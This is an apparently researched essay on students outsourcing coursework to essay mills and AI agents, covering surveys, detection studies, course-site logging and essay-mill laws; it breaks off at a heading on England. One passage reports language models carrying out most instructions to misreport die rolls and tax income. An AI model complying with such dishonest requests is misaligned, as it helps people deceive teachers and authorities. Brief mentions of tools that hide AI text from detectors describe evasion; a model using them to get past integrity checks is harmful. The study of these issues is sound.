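Rundle, Curtis and Clare (2019), in *Why Students Do Not Engage in Contract Cheating*, asked students who had never paid for an assignment what stopped them. They recruited 1,808 people through a Western Australian university's research portal, a survey-sharing site and social media. After dropping the 27 who admitted buying work, along with people who weren't enrolled or had skipped too many questions, they had 1,204. These students rated 21 possible reasons from 1 (not a reason at all) to 5 (the main reason). The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers tend to go together, to sort the reasons into five groups:

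| Group of reasons | Average score | Highest-scoring reason in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Morals and norms | 3.67 | Buying is wrong or immoral (4.20) |
| Wanting to learn | 3.52 | I would only be cheating myself (3.83) |
| Fear of being caught and punished | 2.95 | It could harm my career (3.37) |
| Confidence in oneself and mistrust of others | 2.65 | I don't trust people to do it well (2.93) |
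| Lack of opportunity | 1.58 | I wouldn't know where to find a writer (2.09) |

Wanting the sense of achievement from doing the work had the second-highest score overall, 3.86, but the researchers left it out of the groups because it fitted two equally well. *University students' understanding of contract cheating* (Erguvan, 2022), based on focus groups with 25 first-year students in Kuwait, also found that those who didn't cheat had a strong desire to learn, confidence in their own ability and high moral values.

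Students in both studies may have overstated their honesty, since it is more comfortable to claim honesty than to admit being afraid or short of money. The British experiment suggests that fear matters more than these scores imply, because even a 1% chance of being caught made a large difference to what students chose. Rundle and colleagues' sample was also 87.5% women, and a fifth of the students in it were studying psychology.

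Software removes most of the reasons in the bottom two rows, because an agent costs little, is easy to find, and lets students test it before they trust it. These were the weakest reasons on average, but students who cited lack of opportunity also tended to cite mistrust and fear, and were slightly less likely to say that they wanted to learn. Students with less self-control also cited lack of opportunity more. The averages may therefore hide a group of students who hold back mainly for practical reasons, and whom only the fear of being caught would stop from using an agent.

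The desire to learn should still deter students from using agents to cheat, because a student learns no more from an agent's essay than from a ghostwriter's. But it has probably never deterred cheating equally on every assignment, since a student who cares about becoming a nurse may not care at all about a compulsory discussion post.

The remaining reason, that buying work is wrong, was also the strongest. Rundle and colleagues defined contract cheating as paying a third party, so the students were judging a purchase. They might have judged a free AI agent less harshly.

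### Asking a machine to lie

Researchers often measure dishonesty with a task in which a participant sees a die roll, reports the number and earns more for reporting a higher one. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) used this task in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* to test whether people cheat more when a machine makes the report for them.

In the first experiment, 597 adults in the United States each saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The researchers assigned people at random to four ways of reporting:

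| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | 95% |
| A machine following rules | Chose which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Picked one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
| A machine given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

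In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

The dial may have encouraged less deliberate cheating than the 15% honesty figure suggests. It had seven positions, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as a cheat 86% of the time, almost exactly the rate in the experiment. Some participants may also have chosen a middle setting as a compromise without thinking of it as a lie. The main findings held when the researchers compared the totals reported instead of sorting people into categories, but careless settings would raise those totals too.

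Still, the order of the results fits the researchers' explanation that people are reluctant to cheat because they dislike seeing themselves as dishonest or being seen that way. Someone who writes rules has to state the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a 6 whenever the roll is a 1, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave it unstated and say that the machine worked out the method. Honesty fell even when people wrote explicit rules, which the researchers had not expected. This suggests that it is easier to lie when someone or something else delivers the lie.

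A student who tells an agent to finish everything due today is also giving a vague instruction. But students usually type such instructions in ordinary language, and the results were less dramatic when people in a third study did the same. In that study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for an AI model to report the rolls. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked the AI model to cheat more than they asked the human to. Independent human raters judged that 40% of the instructions asked for cheating, so some participants may have played down what they wanted.

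Köbis and colleagues found a small difference when they replaced the die-roll task with a tax-reporting task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then gave instructions on how much of it to declare for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%.

These results suggest that the wording a product requires matters more than whether a person or software does the work. Typing "write my essay on Hamlet" makes a student say what they are doing. A product with a "catch me up" button would be more like the dial, and its seller would have good reason to design it that way.

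### Workers who refuse

The researchers also recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions in the die-roll study, and paid them more for doing what whoever wrote them wanted. When told to cheat as much as possible, about half still reported honestly. Across the die-roll and tax tasks, people carried out about 25% to 40% of such requests, while four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

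The difference between asking a person and using an agent matters little for essay mills, whose writers have already agreed to do students' work. It matters more for friends and relatives, who may say no, or agree once and refuse the second time. A student with an agent doesn't have to ask anyone, and so loses a chance to be told that the request is wrong.

In the die-roll task, telling the models that dishonesty was wrong in general did little to stop three of the four from misreporting rolls. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. Newer models may respond differently. Coursework is also harder for an AI company to handle, because a request for an essay is not dishonest in itself. Whether it is cheating depends on the course's rules and on what the student does with the essay, and the model may have no information about either.

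### Why a die roll may not stand for a degree

Participants in the experiment were allowed to delegate, and the only dishonest act was the false report, so they could use the machine and stay honest. A student can't honestly hand over a whole assignment in a course that forbids it, because the delegation is itself the cheating. A student who gives a vague instruction may not know how the agent will do the work, but still knows that they didn't do it themselves.

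The stakes were also tiny, since participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying and faced no punishment. Reporting a die roll teaches nothing, so the desire to learn, which Rundle and colleagues' students ranked second, played no part in the decision. The participants were about 45 years old on average, so most were not typical undergraduates.

Researchers have used the die-roll task in hundreds of studies, and Köbis and colleagues cite work linking it to fare-dodging and misconduct at school. The task is probably a reasonable guide to who is willing to tell a small lie, but it is a poorer guide to how many people would let a machine do a degree for them.

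The experiments offer some evidence against high demand. After trying the task themselves and delegating it to both a human and a machine, 74% of participants in the third study said they would rather do it themselves in future, and the share was the same in the tax study. This preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who cheated shared it. Reporting ten numbers takes little time, though, so people might feel differently about a 2,000-word essay.

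Other experiments suggest that people behave worse when they think no person is involved. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that Cohn and colleagues found people cheated about three times as much when interacting with a machine as with a human, and that dishonest people preferred the machine. This bears on how much students' dislike of buying essays was about the writer, which the British essay experiment left open. But Cohn and colleagues' participants cheated while interacting with a machine, whereas a student who uses an agent is still deceiving a human teacher.

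### Work from friends, for nothing

Students can already outsource work without paying. They can ask people they know or, according to TEQSA's *What is contract cheating?*, use credits they have built up on commercial sites. Unpaid help is more common than paid help.

*International Predictors of Contract Cheating in Higher Education* (Awdry and Ives, 2022) used a survey that ran in 22 languages in 2017 and 2018. It found that 16.9% of students had outsourced work by some route, including through people they knew, and 7.4% had done so through commercial sites. The 7.4% includes students who didn't pay, because some sites let them download work for free or in exchange for their own. The survey spread through contacts and social networks, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for students in general. The gap between them is more informative, and it is consistent with the 2016 Australian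 survey, in which few of the students who had obtained an assignment reported paying for it.

In a separate paper, Awdry and Ives found that students were more likely to get work from acquaintances if they knew of others cheating or believed cheating could be acceptable. Age, gender and other personal characteristics did not predict it. Awdry and Ives conclude that measures against essay mills are unlikely to reduce this practice. In their later paper, it was more common among students working in their first language, which fits the earlier suggestion that second-language students know fewer people who could help.

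The surveys can't show whether students turn to friends more often than to essay mills because it feels less like cheating, or because a friend is cheaper, easier to find and easier to trust. Students who said that cheating was acceptable in some situation, such as when they didn't understand the topic, were only slightly more likely to use essay mills, and each such belief explained less than 1% of the variation in use. This doesn't show that morals are irrelevant, because beliefs usually explain little about rare behaviour, but it does show that many students who can excuse cheating never buy an essay.

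A considerate student won't often ask a friend to do an assignment, because each one takes the friend an evening, but the student has no such reason to limit their use of software.

### How students judge help from AI

Nobody seems to have asked students to judge a paid writer, a friend and an AI agent side by side. The closest evidence is a survey that asked the same students about both AI and older kinds of cheating. In *Generative AI-related academic misconduct among medical students*, Yang (2026) surveyed 359 students at a Chinese university in September 2026. Over the previous academic year, 14.2% had submitted AI-generated work without the required disclosure. Only 3.9% had commissioned work or produced it for someone else. The question combined the two, so at most 3.9% had commissioned work.

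Students who had cheated with AI were more likely to have cheated in older ways too. Of the 64 students who had submitted undisclosed AI work or used AI to disguise text from detectors, 37 had also cheated in an older way, such as sharing answers in an online test. Among the other 295 students, only 15 had. The 27 who had cheated only with AI may include some who would not otherwise have cheated, but a survey taken at one time can't prove it.

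The AI users excused AI use more readily than other students and thought it was more common, but they saw about as much risk in it. Once Yang controlled for these beliefs, unclear rules did not help predict AI use. *Perceived factors associated with self-reported AI-assisted academic cheating among undergraduate students* (Nguyen and Duong, 2026) did find a link between ambiguity and cheating among 863 students in Vietnam, but its measure combined ambiguity with weak institutional rules and the ease of using the technology, so any of the three could be responsible.

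Students distinguish between amounts of AI help. In *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?*, a 2025 study of computing students at several institutions, 43% of university students thought it ethical to have AI generate small parts of an assignment, but only 8.3% thought it ethical to generate the whole assignment and submit it after understanding it. The second figure was higher among college students (26.1%) and high school students (34.9%), so the next students to reach university may be more tolerant, unless they change their minds once they get there.

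Full delegation goes further than the act these students were judging, because the student doesn't read the work. Presumably fewer than 8.3% of the university students would call that ethical. But almost half of them admitted they had used AI inappropriately at some point, so many had done things they disapproved of, though perhaps nothing as serious as submitting a whole assignment written by AI.

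Lavik, Ness and colleagues (2026) tested such judgements in an experiment at the University of Bergen in Norway. About 350 students read up to three short descriptions of a student who had handed in a compulsory assignment. The descriptions randomly varied the student's age, gender and subject, and whether the student had used no AI, used it to improve the structure, or used it to generate the answer. Every description said that the course allowed AI if students stated how they had used it. Respondents still gave the generated answer the least support, which suggests that they objected to more than rule-breaking. Most respondents were from the humanities, where students may value their own writing more. The same design could compare ghostwriters with agents by varying who wrote the answer, whether the student paid for it and whether the student read it.

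### The excuses that remain when the student does nothing

Interviews give a better idea of how students who disapprove of AI cheating justify doing it. For *It's OK Because* (2026), Kim, Toyama and colleagues spoke to 20 undergraduates from 12 American universities who used AI for writing at least sometimes, and read the chat logs the students shared. They found 23 justifications, the most common being that the assignment was "busywork". Some students said that copying AI text had no human victim, and others compared a chatbot to the university's writing centre.

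Seven of the 23 justifications rely on the student having contributed something to the work, such as supplying the ideas, choosing the sources, paraphrasing the output or checking its facts. Most of these no longer hold when an agent does the whole assignment. One student argued that "I'm the person who has come up with the prompts", which a student who types a single instruction could still say, though less convincingly. The claim that students learn by rewriting the AI's text also fails if they never see the text.

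The excuses that coursework is busywork, that AI saves time, that teachers don't care and that everyone else is doing it don't depend on the student contributing to the work, so they apply equally to using an agent. One participant had posted AI text in online discussions without reading the textbook, and called this "probably less ethical" than other uses. The same participant admitted ignoring teachers' bans on AI, saying of one case, "I'm lying to them now, and that's wrong". Fifteen of the 20 participants moved back and forth between justifications in this way.

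Students made excuses for cheating before AI too. *Why Do Students Cheat?* describes interviews with 191 psychology and engineering undergraduates about times they had plagiarised or otherwise cheated. Most had not at first recognised what they did as cheating. They generally thought cheating was wrong, but often saw their own case as an acceptable exception. Software gives students many more occasions to excuse themselves in this way.

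### Payment or full delegation as the line

One reading of this evidence is that paying someone for work feels like deliberate cheating in a way that using software doesn't. Harper and Prentice (2024) describe a common view of contract cheating as "deliberate, pre-planned and intentional". Someone ordering an essay has to find a seller, describe the assignment, pay and wait. Someone with an agent may already subscribe to it for other reasons and use it for permitted work. This reading fits the Chinese survey, in which far more students submitted AI work than commissioned work from someone else. It also fits the popularity of unpaid help from friends, though price and convenience could explain both.

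The other reading is that most students won't hand over all their work, whether to a person or to software. The Bergen experiment and the 8.3% figure support this, as do the high scores for wanting to learn and for a sense of achievement. But these are mostly statements of principle, and the American interviews show how easily students can make exceptions to their principles.

I think the second reading is closer to the truth for work students value, and the first for work they don't. Few students are likely to decide at the start of a degree to let an agent do it all, but many more will let one do a weekly quiz they consider pointless. If so, the number of students who outsource something should grow much faster than the number who outsource a whole course.

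The two numbers could still end up close in courses made up mostly of small online tasks. A student who finds a separate excuse for handing each quiz and discussion post to an agent may end up having done none of the course, without ever deciding to. Students who paid a human stand-in several hundred dollars to take a whole course had to make that decision at the start.

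## How often markers and software catch outsourced work

The chance of being caught strongly affected what students chose in the British essay experiment. In real courses, markers who aren't looking for outsourced work seem to notice almost none of it. *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018), by Phillip Dawson and Wendy Sutherland-Smith, describes two tests of this. In one, markers graded 26 history assignments from essay mills without being told anything about contract cheating. They suspected none, most of the assignments passed, and 23 had acceptable results in Turnitin's text-matching software. In the other, by Medway and colleagues, the ten markers didn't suspect either of the two bought essays.

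### Markers who were looking

Dawson and Sutherland-Smith then led three experiments in which markers knew some of the work might have been bought. Each marker judged 20 assignments, 14 written by students and six supplied by essay mills.

| Experiment | Markers | Detection rate | False accusation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, no training | 7 | 62% | 4% |
| Training study, before the workshop | 15 | 58% | 17% |
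| Training study, after the workshop (20 new assignments) | The same 15 | 82% | 13% |
| Software study, before seeing the report | 24 | 48% | No significant difference between the two |
| Software study, after seeing the report | The same 24 | 59% | No significant difference between the two |

The pilot in *Can markers detect contract cheating?* (Dawson and Sutherland-Smith, 2018) used a single set of second-year psychology assignments. Seven markers each had six bought assignments to catch, and they caught one about 26 times out of 42. They wrongly suspected about four of the 98 pieces of students' own work. With numbers this small, the true rate could be anywhere from 46% to 76% for detection and from 1% to 11% for false accusations.

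The training study was larger, with 600 decisions across marketing, genetics, psychology and nutrition. Before training, its markers wrongly suspected 17% of students' own work, compared with 4% in the pilot. Even its psychology markers, who had second-year assignments like the pilot's markers, wrongly suspected 21%. The pilot's low rate therefore looks like luck in the choice of markers or scripts, and 17% is the safer guess for untrained markers.

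Between the two rounds, the markers attended a three-hour workshop. In groups, they discussed four assignments that had misled many of them, learned after each discussion whether the assignment was bought, and listed warning signs. Their detection rate then rose by 24 percentage points. Two marketing markers went from catching four of 12 bought assignments to catching all 12, with no false accusations. The researchers acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from practice, because they had no comparison group that marked twice without a workshop.

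The software study tested an early version of Turnitin's Authorship Investigate, which compares an assignment with the same student's earlier work. Markers made their decisions, then read the software's report and could change their minds. Their detection rate rose from 48% to 59%, which means each marker caught, on average, about two-thirds of one extra assignment out of six. Turnitin's *Machine learning effective in catching contract cheating* presents this as a success, and Times Higher Education's *Six out of 10 contract cheating cases spotted using new software* (2019) quotes the researchers calling it "very exciting". Turnitin paid for the study and employed one of its authors, although it had agreed to publication whatever the results. Markers might also have caught a few more by taking a second look without the report.

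All three detection rates probably overstate how well markers catch outsourced work, because essay mills often sell bad work, and well-written work should be harder to catch. The researchers bought six assignments for the pilot and 48 for the training study. The total of 54 matches the number in Sutherland-Smith and Dullaghan's test of what sellers deliver, where about half failed, so these are probably the same assignments.

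### If 50 scripts in 1,000 were outsourced

In the experiments, 30% of the scripts were bought, which is far more than a marker would normally meet. Suppose instead that a course receives 1,000 scripts and that students outsourced 50 of them (5%). At the pilot's rates, the markers would make:

- 50 × 0.62 = 31 correct accusations
- 950 × 0.04 = 38 wrong accusations

The markers would accuse 69 students, more than half of them innocent, and miss 19 outsourced scripts. In the pilot, about 26 of 30 accusations were right. The markers are equally skilled in both cases, but here there are 19 honest scripts for every outsourced one, compared with a little over two in the pilot.

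The training study's rates give worse results, because even a small rise in the false accusation rate affects so many honest students:

| Rates used | Right accusations | Wrong accusations | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 31 | 38 | 45% |
| Training study, before the workshop | 29 | 162 | 15% |
| Training study, after the workshop | 41 | 124 | 25% |

Trained markers catch the most cheats here but still accuse three innocent students for every guilty one. Markers in a real course would probably be more cautious, since a wrong accusation in an experiment harms nobody, but they would also miss more outsourced work as a result.

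For paid ghostwriting, 5% of scripts is probably too high, because the Australian estimate of 2% to 8% counts students who have ever bought an assignment. If students outsourced only 1% of scripts, the pilot's markers would correctly flag six of every 1,000 scripts and wrongly flag 40. AI could push the share much higher, and at 20% the same markers would correctly flag 124 and wrongly flag 32. A marker's suspicion is therefore more likely to be right as outsourcing spreads, provided that markers can spot an agent's work as well as they spotted the essay mills'.

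### The clues an agent would leave

Dawson and Sutherland-Smith chose not to publish their markers' lists of warning signs because the lists varied a lot between subjects and sellers could have used them to improve their products. But a tip sheet from Deakin University (2018) gives some examples based on the pilot. Bought assignments tended to leave out required tables, figures and reflection. When a task asked for psychological theory about development, sellers used medical theory instead, and they often left out the main theorists covered in the course.

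The sellers in the training study had the same instructions, required materials and marking criteria as students, so their mistakes seem to come less from missing information than from not reading it closely. That is understandable in writers who need to finish several essays a day. An agent can read the whole course site in minutes, including the rubric, the slides and every announcement, so a lack of time shouldn't make it miss a required table or a theorist from week three's reading.

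Markers should still find some clues that an agent did the work, at least for a while. An agent doesn't know what the class discussed unless someone posted it, and it would have to invent a reflection on the student's own work placement. A teacher who knows the student might notice, but in a large online course, where agents are most useful, the teacher often won't know the student well enough.

A change of style is only a clue if the university has earlier work for comparison, and Joey Sanchez's professors had none. Authorship software has the same problem if an agent has written all of a student's work since the first week. The style never changes, so the software would find one consistent author but couldn't show that it wasn't the student. For a useful comparison, the university would need at least one piece of writing that staff had watched the student produce.

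AI does leave one clue that human ghostwriters don't, because its prose has statistical habits that software can learn to recognise.

### AI text and the people who mark it

Markers have done badly at spotting AI text when nobody warned them about it. In a study published in 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues submitted exam answers written entirely by AI to five psychology modules at a British university, under the names of invented students. Markers raised no concerns about 94% of them, and the AI's grades were on average half a grade boundary higher than real students'. The answers came from GPT-4. Newer models write better, so the grades would probably be higher today. Markers have also had more practice at recognising AI text, so the detection rate could have moved either way.

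Students' own reports suggest that few get caught. In The Harvard Crimson's 2026 survey of graduating students, a third admitted using AI without permission, and 93% of those said they weren't caught. These figures come from Inside Higher Ed's *Leading Through the AI Chaos* (2026), a page advertising a webinar sponsored by a proctoring company. Many of these students will have used AI more than once, so the chance of getting caught on any one assignment was probably well below 7%.

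Knowing that AI text may be present helps people spot it, but they still make mistakes. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme to rate up to 100 application essays each, half of them probably written by AI. Given one AI essay and one human essay, an officer would find the AI essay more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers had no independent record of who wrote each essay, so they used the verdicts of GPTZero, a commercial detector, as the answer key. Any mistakes GPTZero made would therefore count against the officers.

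The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected of being AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for essay quality and GPTZero's classification. Teachers can likewise lower marks on suspicion without making an accusation. That may deter some students from using AI, but students whose own writing sounds like AI can't contest a penalty they haven't been told about.

### Testing the detectors

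The best evidence that detectors have improved is how rarely they flag writing that predates ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays from nearly 7,500 applications, and it flagged almost none from the three admissions rounds before ChatGPT could have had much influence. By 2025, it was flagging at least one essay from 56% of applicants, even though the programme had banned AI.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested two AI detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on the abstracts of published research. Neither flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The researchers then had an AI model write new abstracts from the articles themselves, the closest of their tests to an agent writing an essay. Pangram caught about 97% of these, and GPTZero about 85%.

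The software made no errors in 306 abstracts, which makes a false accusation rate above about 1% unlikely, though the rate may not be zero. In the course with 50 outsourced scripts, software this good would do far better than any of the markers, catching 42 to 49 of the scripts and accusing at most nine or ten honest students.

In real courses, however, many students write their own work and then use AI to improve it, often with permission. When Karr and colleagues had the AI model polish the original abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% of the older ones and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. The researchers treat this polishing as a stand-in for permitted help, but they had asked the model to rewrite the prose, so a student who only corrected some grammar would probably be less likely to be flagged. Most detectors also struggle with essays that a person and an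 AI produced together, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026).

Detectors may also be less accurate in some subjects than in others. Among the recent abstracts that Karr and colleagues had left unchanged, Pangram flagged 2% in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians may use AI far more than chemists, or their ordinary prose may look more like AI's. The researchers couldn't tell which, because nobody knows how those abstracts were written. Tools that disguise AI text can also defeat detectors.

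Critics of detectors often cite a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so adding AI text made the essays look more human to the detectors. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes these results but cautions that they may not apply to current systems. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, still presents the 61% as evidence that detectors fail. Isley and colleagues, using a current detector, found no higher false accusation rate among international applicants or people who had taken an English test.

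Style still affects some detectors. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 13 detectors' scores on 135,389 documents before and after professional editing. Editing raised some detectors' scores and lowered others', and the change was large enough to matter for seven of them. A student's risk of a false accusation therefore depends partly on which detector the university has bought.

Small error rates also add up. If a university scanned 20 pieces of work from each student, and 1% of honest pieces triggered a flag at random, 18% of honest students would get at least one flag. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on students whose natural style resembles AI's. Fewer honest students would then be flagged, but those who were might get several flags, which a panel could easily mistake for independent evidence of cheating.

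Some universities have stopped relying on detectors. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) describes the trend in the United States. In Britain, Southampton, Newcastle and Westminster have decided to let their Turnitin contracts end (Luckhurst, 2026, *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts*). Southampton and Newcastle cited the use of students' data, so the decisions weren't based purely on accuracy. But Westminster described the company's AI detectors as "probabilistic rather than conclusive", with a recognised risk of false positives.

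### What the course site records

Text detectors cannot check a multiple-choice quiz because the student writes no prose, so the evidence would have to come from the learning management system. These systems can record when an account logged in, which pages it opened and how long it spent on a quiz.

An agent uses the student's account, so Blackboard considers most agent activity indistinguishable from a student's. McMaster University tells its teachers that it is "currently undetectable" in their course system or any other. A spokesperson for Instructure, which makes Canvas, said in The Verge's *Tech companies don't care that students use their AI agents to cheat* that the company "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents" and could not control software running on a student's own device.

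California Virtual Campus suggests that colleges look for AI agents by examining patterns of activity and the time students spend on assessments. Yun Moh, a college instructional designer, told The Verge that IT staff had tried this, looking for accounts that submitted several assignments and quizzes very quickly. They struggled because agents can change their behaviour. Honest students can look suspicious too, since some know the material well and others rush through a week's quizzes on Sunday night.

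Logs are more useful for checking a suspicion that came from somewhere else, as in the Colorado case. They might show, for example, that the account answered 30 questions on a long article without opening it. Even that isn't conclusive, because the student may have read a printed copy.

California Virtual Campus also mentions ways to keep agents out, including multi-factor login, browsers that block other software during a test, and restrictions on the college network. Multi-factor login makes it harder for a stranger to use a student's password, but it doesn't stop a student from logging in and then starting the agent. Restrictions on the college network don't affect students working at home, who are the majority in online courses.

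Blackboard would like AI companies to make their agents identify themselves. Under a proposed technical standard, each request an agent sent to a website would carry a cryptographic signature, a code the site could check to confirm where the request came from. The course site could then show administrators which actions came from agents. This depends on AI companies taking part. Large companies might, which would help because students can already use their general-purpose agents for coursework, but a company selling an agent specifically for cheating has good reason not to.

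Cursive's *Agent Detection via a Multi-Layered Signal Interpretation System* calls the claim that agents are undetectable "a lie" and says that the company can identify them from how a user types and interacts with the computer. Because Cursive sells this product, a university would need independent figures for how often the software misses agents and how often it wrongly flags students, including those who dictate their work or paste in notes they wrote elsewhere.

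### From suspicion to proof

A misconduct panel needs more than a marker's or detector's judgement that something is wrong. It has to decide whether a particular student broke a particular rule, and give reasons that would survive an appeal. Many universities use the balance of probabilities, meaning the panel must think it more likely than not that the student did it. In the course with 50 outsourced scripts, a suspicion from one of the pilot's markers would be right 45% of the time, so on its own it would not meet this fairly low standard.

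Even a higher percentage wouldn't justify convicting a student on a flag alone. If 79% of flagged students were guilty, a panel that convicted all of them would be wrong about one in five. The panel needs evidence specific to each student that would look different if that student were innocent.

Proof of copying was easy to find. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism software, recalls that nobody could argue with a match. Outsourced work has no source text to match, and Dawson and Sutherland-Smith note that proving contract cheating can be almost impossible even when the marker is sure. They think this is probably the main reason staff sometimes don't pursue it. Two-thirds of the 916 Australian academics in one survey had suspected contract cheating at least once. A seller's messages or payment records can prove a case, but universities usually get them only when a deal goes wrong.

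When a student uses an agent, no angry seller can hand over evidence, so the panel is more likely to rely on what the student can produce. Karr and colleagues recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, any AI use the student has disclosed, and the student's explanation of the work. Drafts help honest students most, because they can show how an argument developed. Missing drafts are much weaker evidence, since some people write an essay in one sitting. Software can also now forge a revision history.

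The remaining option is a conversation with the student, which Dawson and Sutherland-Smith also suggest. Unlike a detector, it tests whether the student understands the work. As an invented example, if 80% of students who outsourced an essay couldn't explain it, and 10% of honest students also did badly, perhaps from nerves, then 25 guilty students and four innocent ones would remain of the 69 whom the pilot's markers would accuse. The share of correct accusations would rise from 45% to about 86%.

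Talking to students about their work can still mislead a marker. A student who has read the agent's essay carefully may be able to defend every line, while an honest student who speaks English as an additional language may struggle. Dawson and Sutherland-Smith raise the concern about language themselves. A conversation should expose a student who delegated the whole assignment to an agent more easily than one who bought an essay, because a student who never opened the assignment has nothing to explain. But few teachers would hold one over a weekly quiz worth 1% of the grade.

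The panel also needs a clear rule on AI agents. A signature in the logs might prove that an agent opened the course site, but the student could have used it to list the week's deadlines. California Virtual Campus advises colleges to mention AI agents explicitly in their policies and on each course syllabus. Otherwise, a student can admit to using one and still argue that nobody had forbidden it.

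If each of the 69 conversations lasted half an hour, staff would spend nearly 35 hours on a single assignment, 19 of them with students who had done nothing wrong.

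## Laws against essay mills in England, Australia and New Zealand

Universities struggle to prove that a particular student outsourced an assignment, but a government can take legal action against the seller. New Zealand, Australia and England have each made it an offence to provide or advertise contract cheating services, and they leave universities to discipline the students. New Zealand seems to have used its law once. Australia has blocked hundreds of websites and won a penalty against Chegg, but England has no recorded prosecutions.

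### New Zealand's one case

New Zealand legislated first, in 2011. Its law applies to anyone who provides or advertises a cheating service intending to give a student an unfair advantage, whether or not anyone pays for it. The maximum fine is NZ$10,000. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority can enter premises and issue compliance notices, but it can't prosecute.

Gaumann and Veale (2024), in *AI providers as criminal essay mills?*, compared cheating laws around the world and found only one use of New Zealand's. The country's qualifications authority had received allegations that Ateama, the company behind Assignments4U, was selling assignments to Chinese students. In 2014 the police used a law on the proceeds of crime to go after the company's property.

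Confiscation was probably more effective than the fine, because it can take whatever the seller has earned, while the maximum fine is the same whether someone sells ten essays or thousands. But confiscation worked against Ateama because the company had property in New Zealand, which most online essay sellers don't.

The need to prove intent also helps sellers. Essay mills usually state in their terms that the work is for reference only, and Gaumann and Veale cite a study that found such a disclaimer on all 26 websites it examined. Partly for this reason, England left intent out of its own offence.

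### Australia's blocked websites

Australia's 2020 law prohibits providing, offering or arranging an "academic cheating service" for a student at an Australian higher education provider. Doing so commercially is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. A court can also impose a civil penalty without a criminal conviction, whether or not the service was paid for. For a company, the maximum at 2023 rates was A$782,500 for each contravention. Advertising such a service carries the same penalties.

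Australia's regulator, TEQSA, has had about A$660,000 a year to enforce the law. Gaumann and Veale found no other country with a dedicated budget for enforcement. By 2022 TEQSA had listed 2,333 suspected cheating websites, 579 of them aimed at students in Australia, according to Information Age's *Australians blocked from cheating sites*.

TEQSA's first court order, in October 2021, required Telstra and other internet providers to block two sites, probably run from India. *Cheating Sites* (2021), a post on the law blog barnoldlaw, introduced the judgment with the question "Whack a mole?" TEQSA then negotiated protocols with the main internet providers so that it could block sites without going to court each time. In August 2022 it used them to block 40 sites, which it said were receiving about 450,000 visits a month from people in Australia. The total later reached 475, according to TEQSA's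 *Websites blocked to protect students and academic integrity*. AcademicJobs (2026), a university recruitment site, reports that the regulator blocked more than 80 in November 2025.

Some evidence suggests that the blocks changed how sellers work. Sophia Langford, also writing for AcademicJobs, reports that in 2024 TEQSA described a drop in traffic to cheating websites and a rise in direct approaches to students through email, class groups on social media and messaging apps. The drop is hard to attribute to the blocks because ChatGPT came out less than four months after the first big one. The rise in direct approaches is easier to attribute to them, though sellers losing customers to ChatGPT also had reason to seek out students.

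*On his first day at Sydney Uni, Aaron joined a group chat* (Powers, 2026) describes such approaches, which internet providers can't block. People stopped a first-year student on campus and got him to scan a QR code, which led to a WeChat group of more than 400 members. Accounts posing as classmates befriended him, then offered tutoring. The services for sale included leaked exam papers for $200 to $300 and hidden cameras to use in exams.

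### The case against Chegg

In *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency v Chegg, Inc* (March 2026), the Federal Court of Australia ordered Chegg to pay A$500,000 for three contraventions involving students at Monash University, plus A$150,000 in costs. This was the first penalty under the 2020 law, according to TEQSA's *Chegg penalised for contravening academic cheating laws*.

One of the three students uploaded a water engineering assignment to Chegg's question-and-answer service. An expert working for Chegg's Indian subsidiary posted a handwritten solution, and the work the student later submitted contained the same errors. Another student uploaded screenshots of a databases exam on the day of the exam and submitted an expert's answers. The third student used a programming answer that a different subscriber had asked for. This didn't help Chegg, because TEQSA doesn't have to prove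 that a seller served a particular student.

Chegg had an honour code, made subscribers agree not to submit its answers as their own, and told its experts not to answer exam questions, but it still admitted the contraventions. A ban on academic dishonesty in an AI company's terms of use is unlikely to protect the company any better.

The penalty was a weak deterrent. It was less than a day's revenue for Chegg, even at the reduced rate of the third quarter of 2026, and it came almost four years after the last of the three contraventions. Chegg was also unusually easy to sue because it is a listed company with a reputation and assets. TEQSA relied on evidence that Monash had gathered from its students, two of whom had admitted using Chegg. A university investigating an agent would have less evidence to find, because an agent writes a new answer for each student and leaves no shared solution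 online with telltale mistakes.

### England's unused offence

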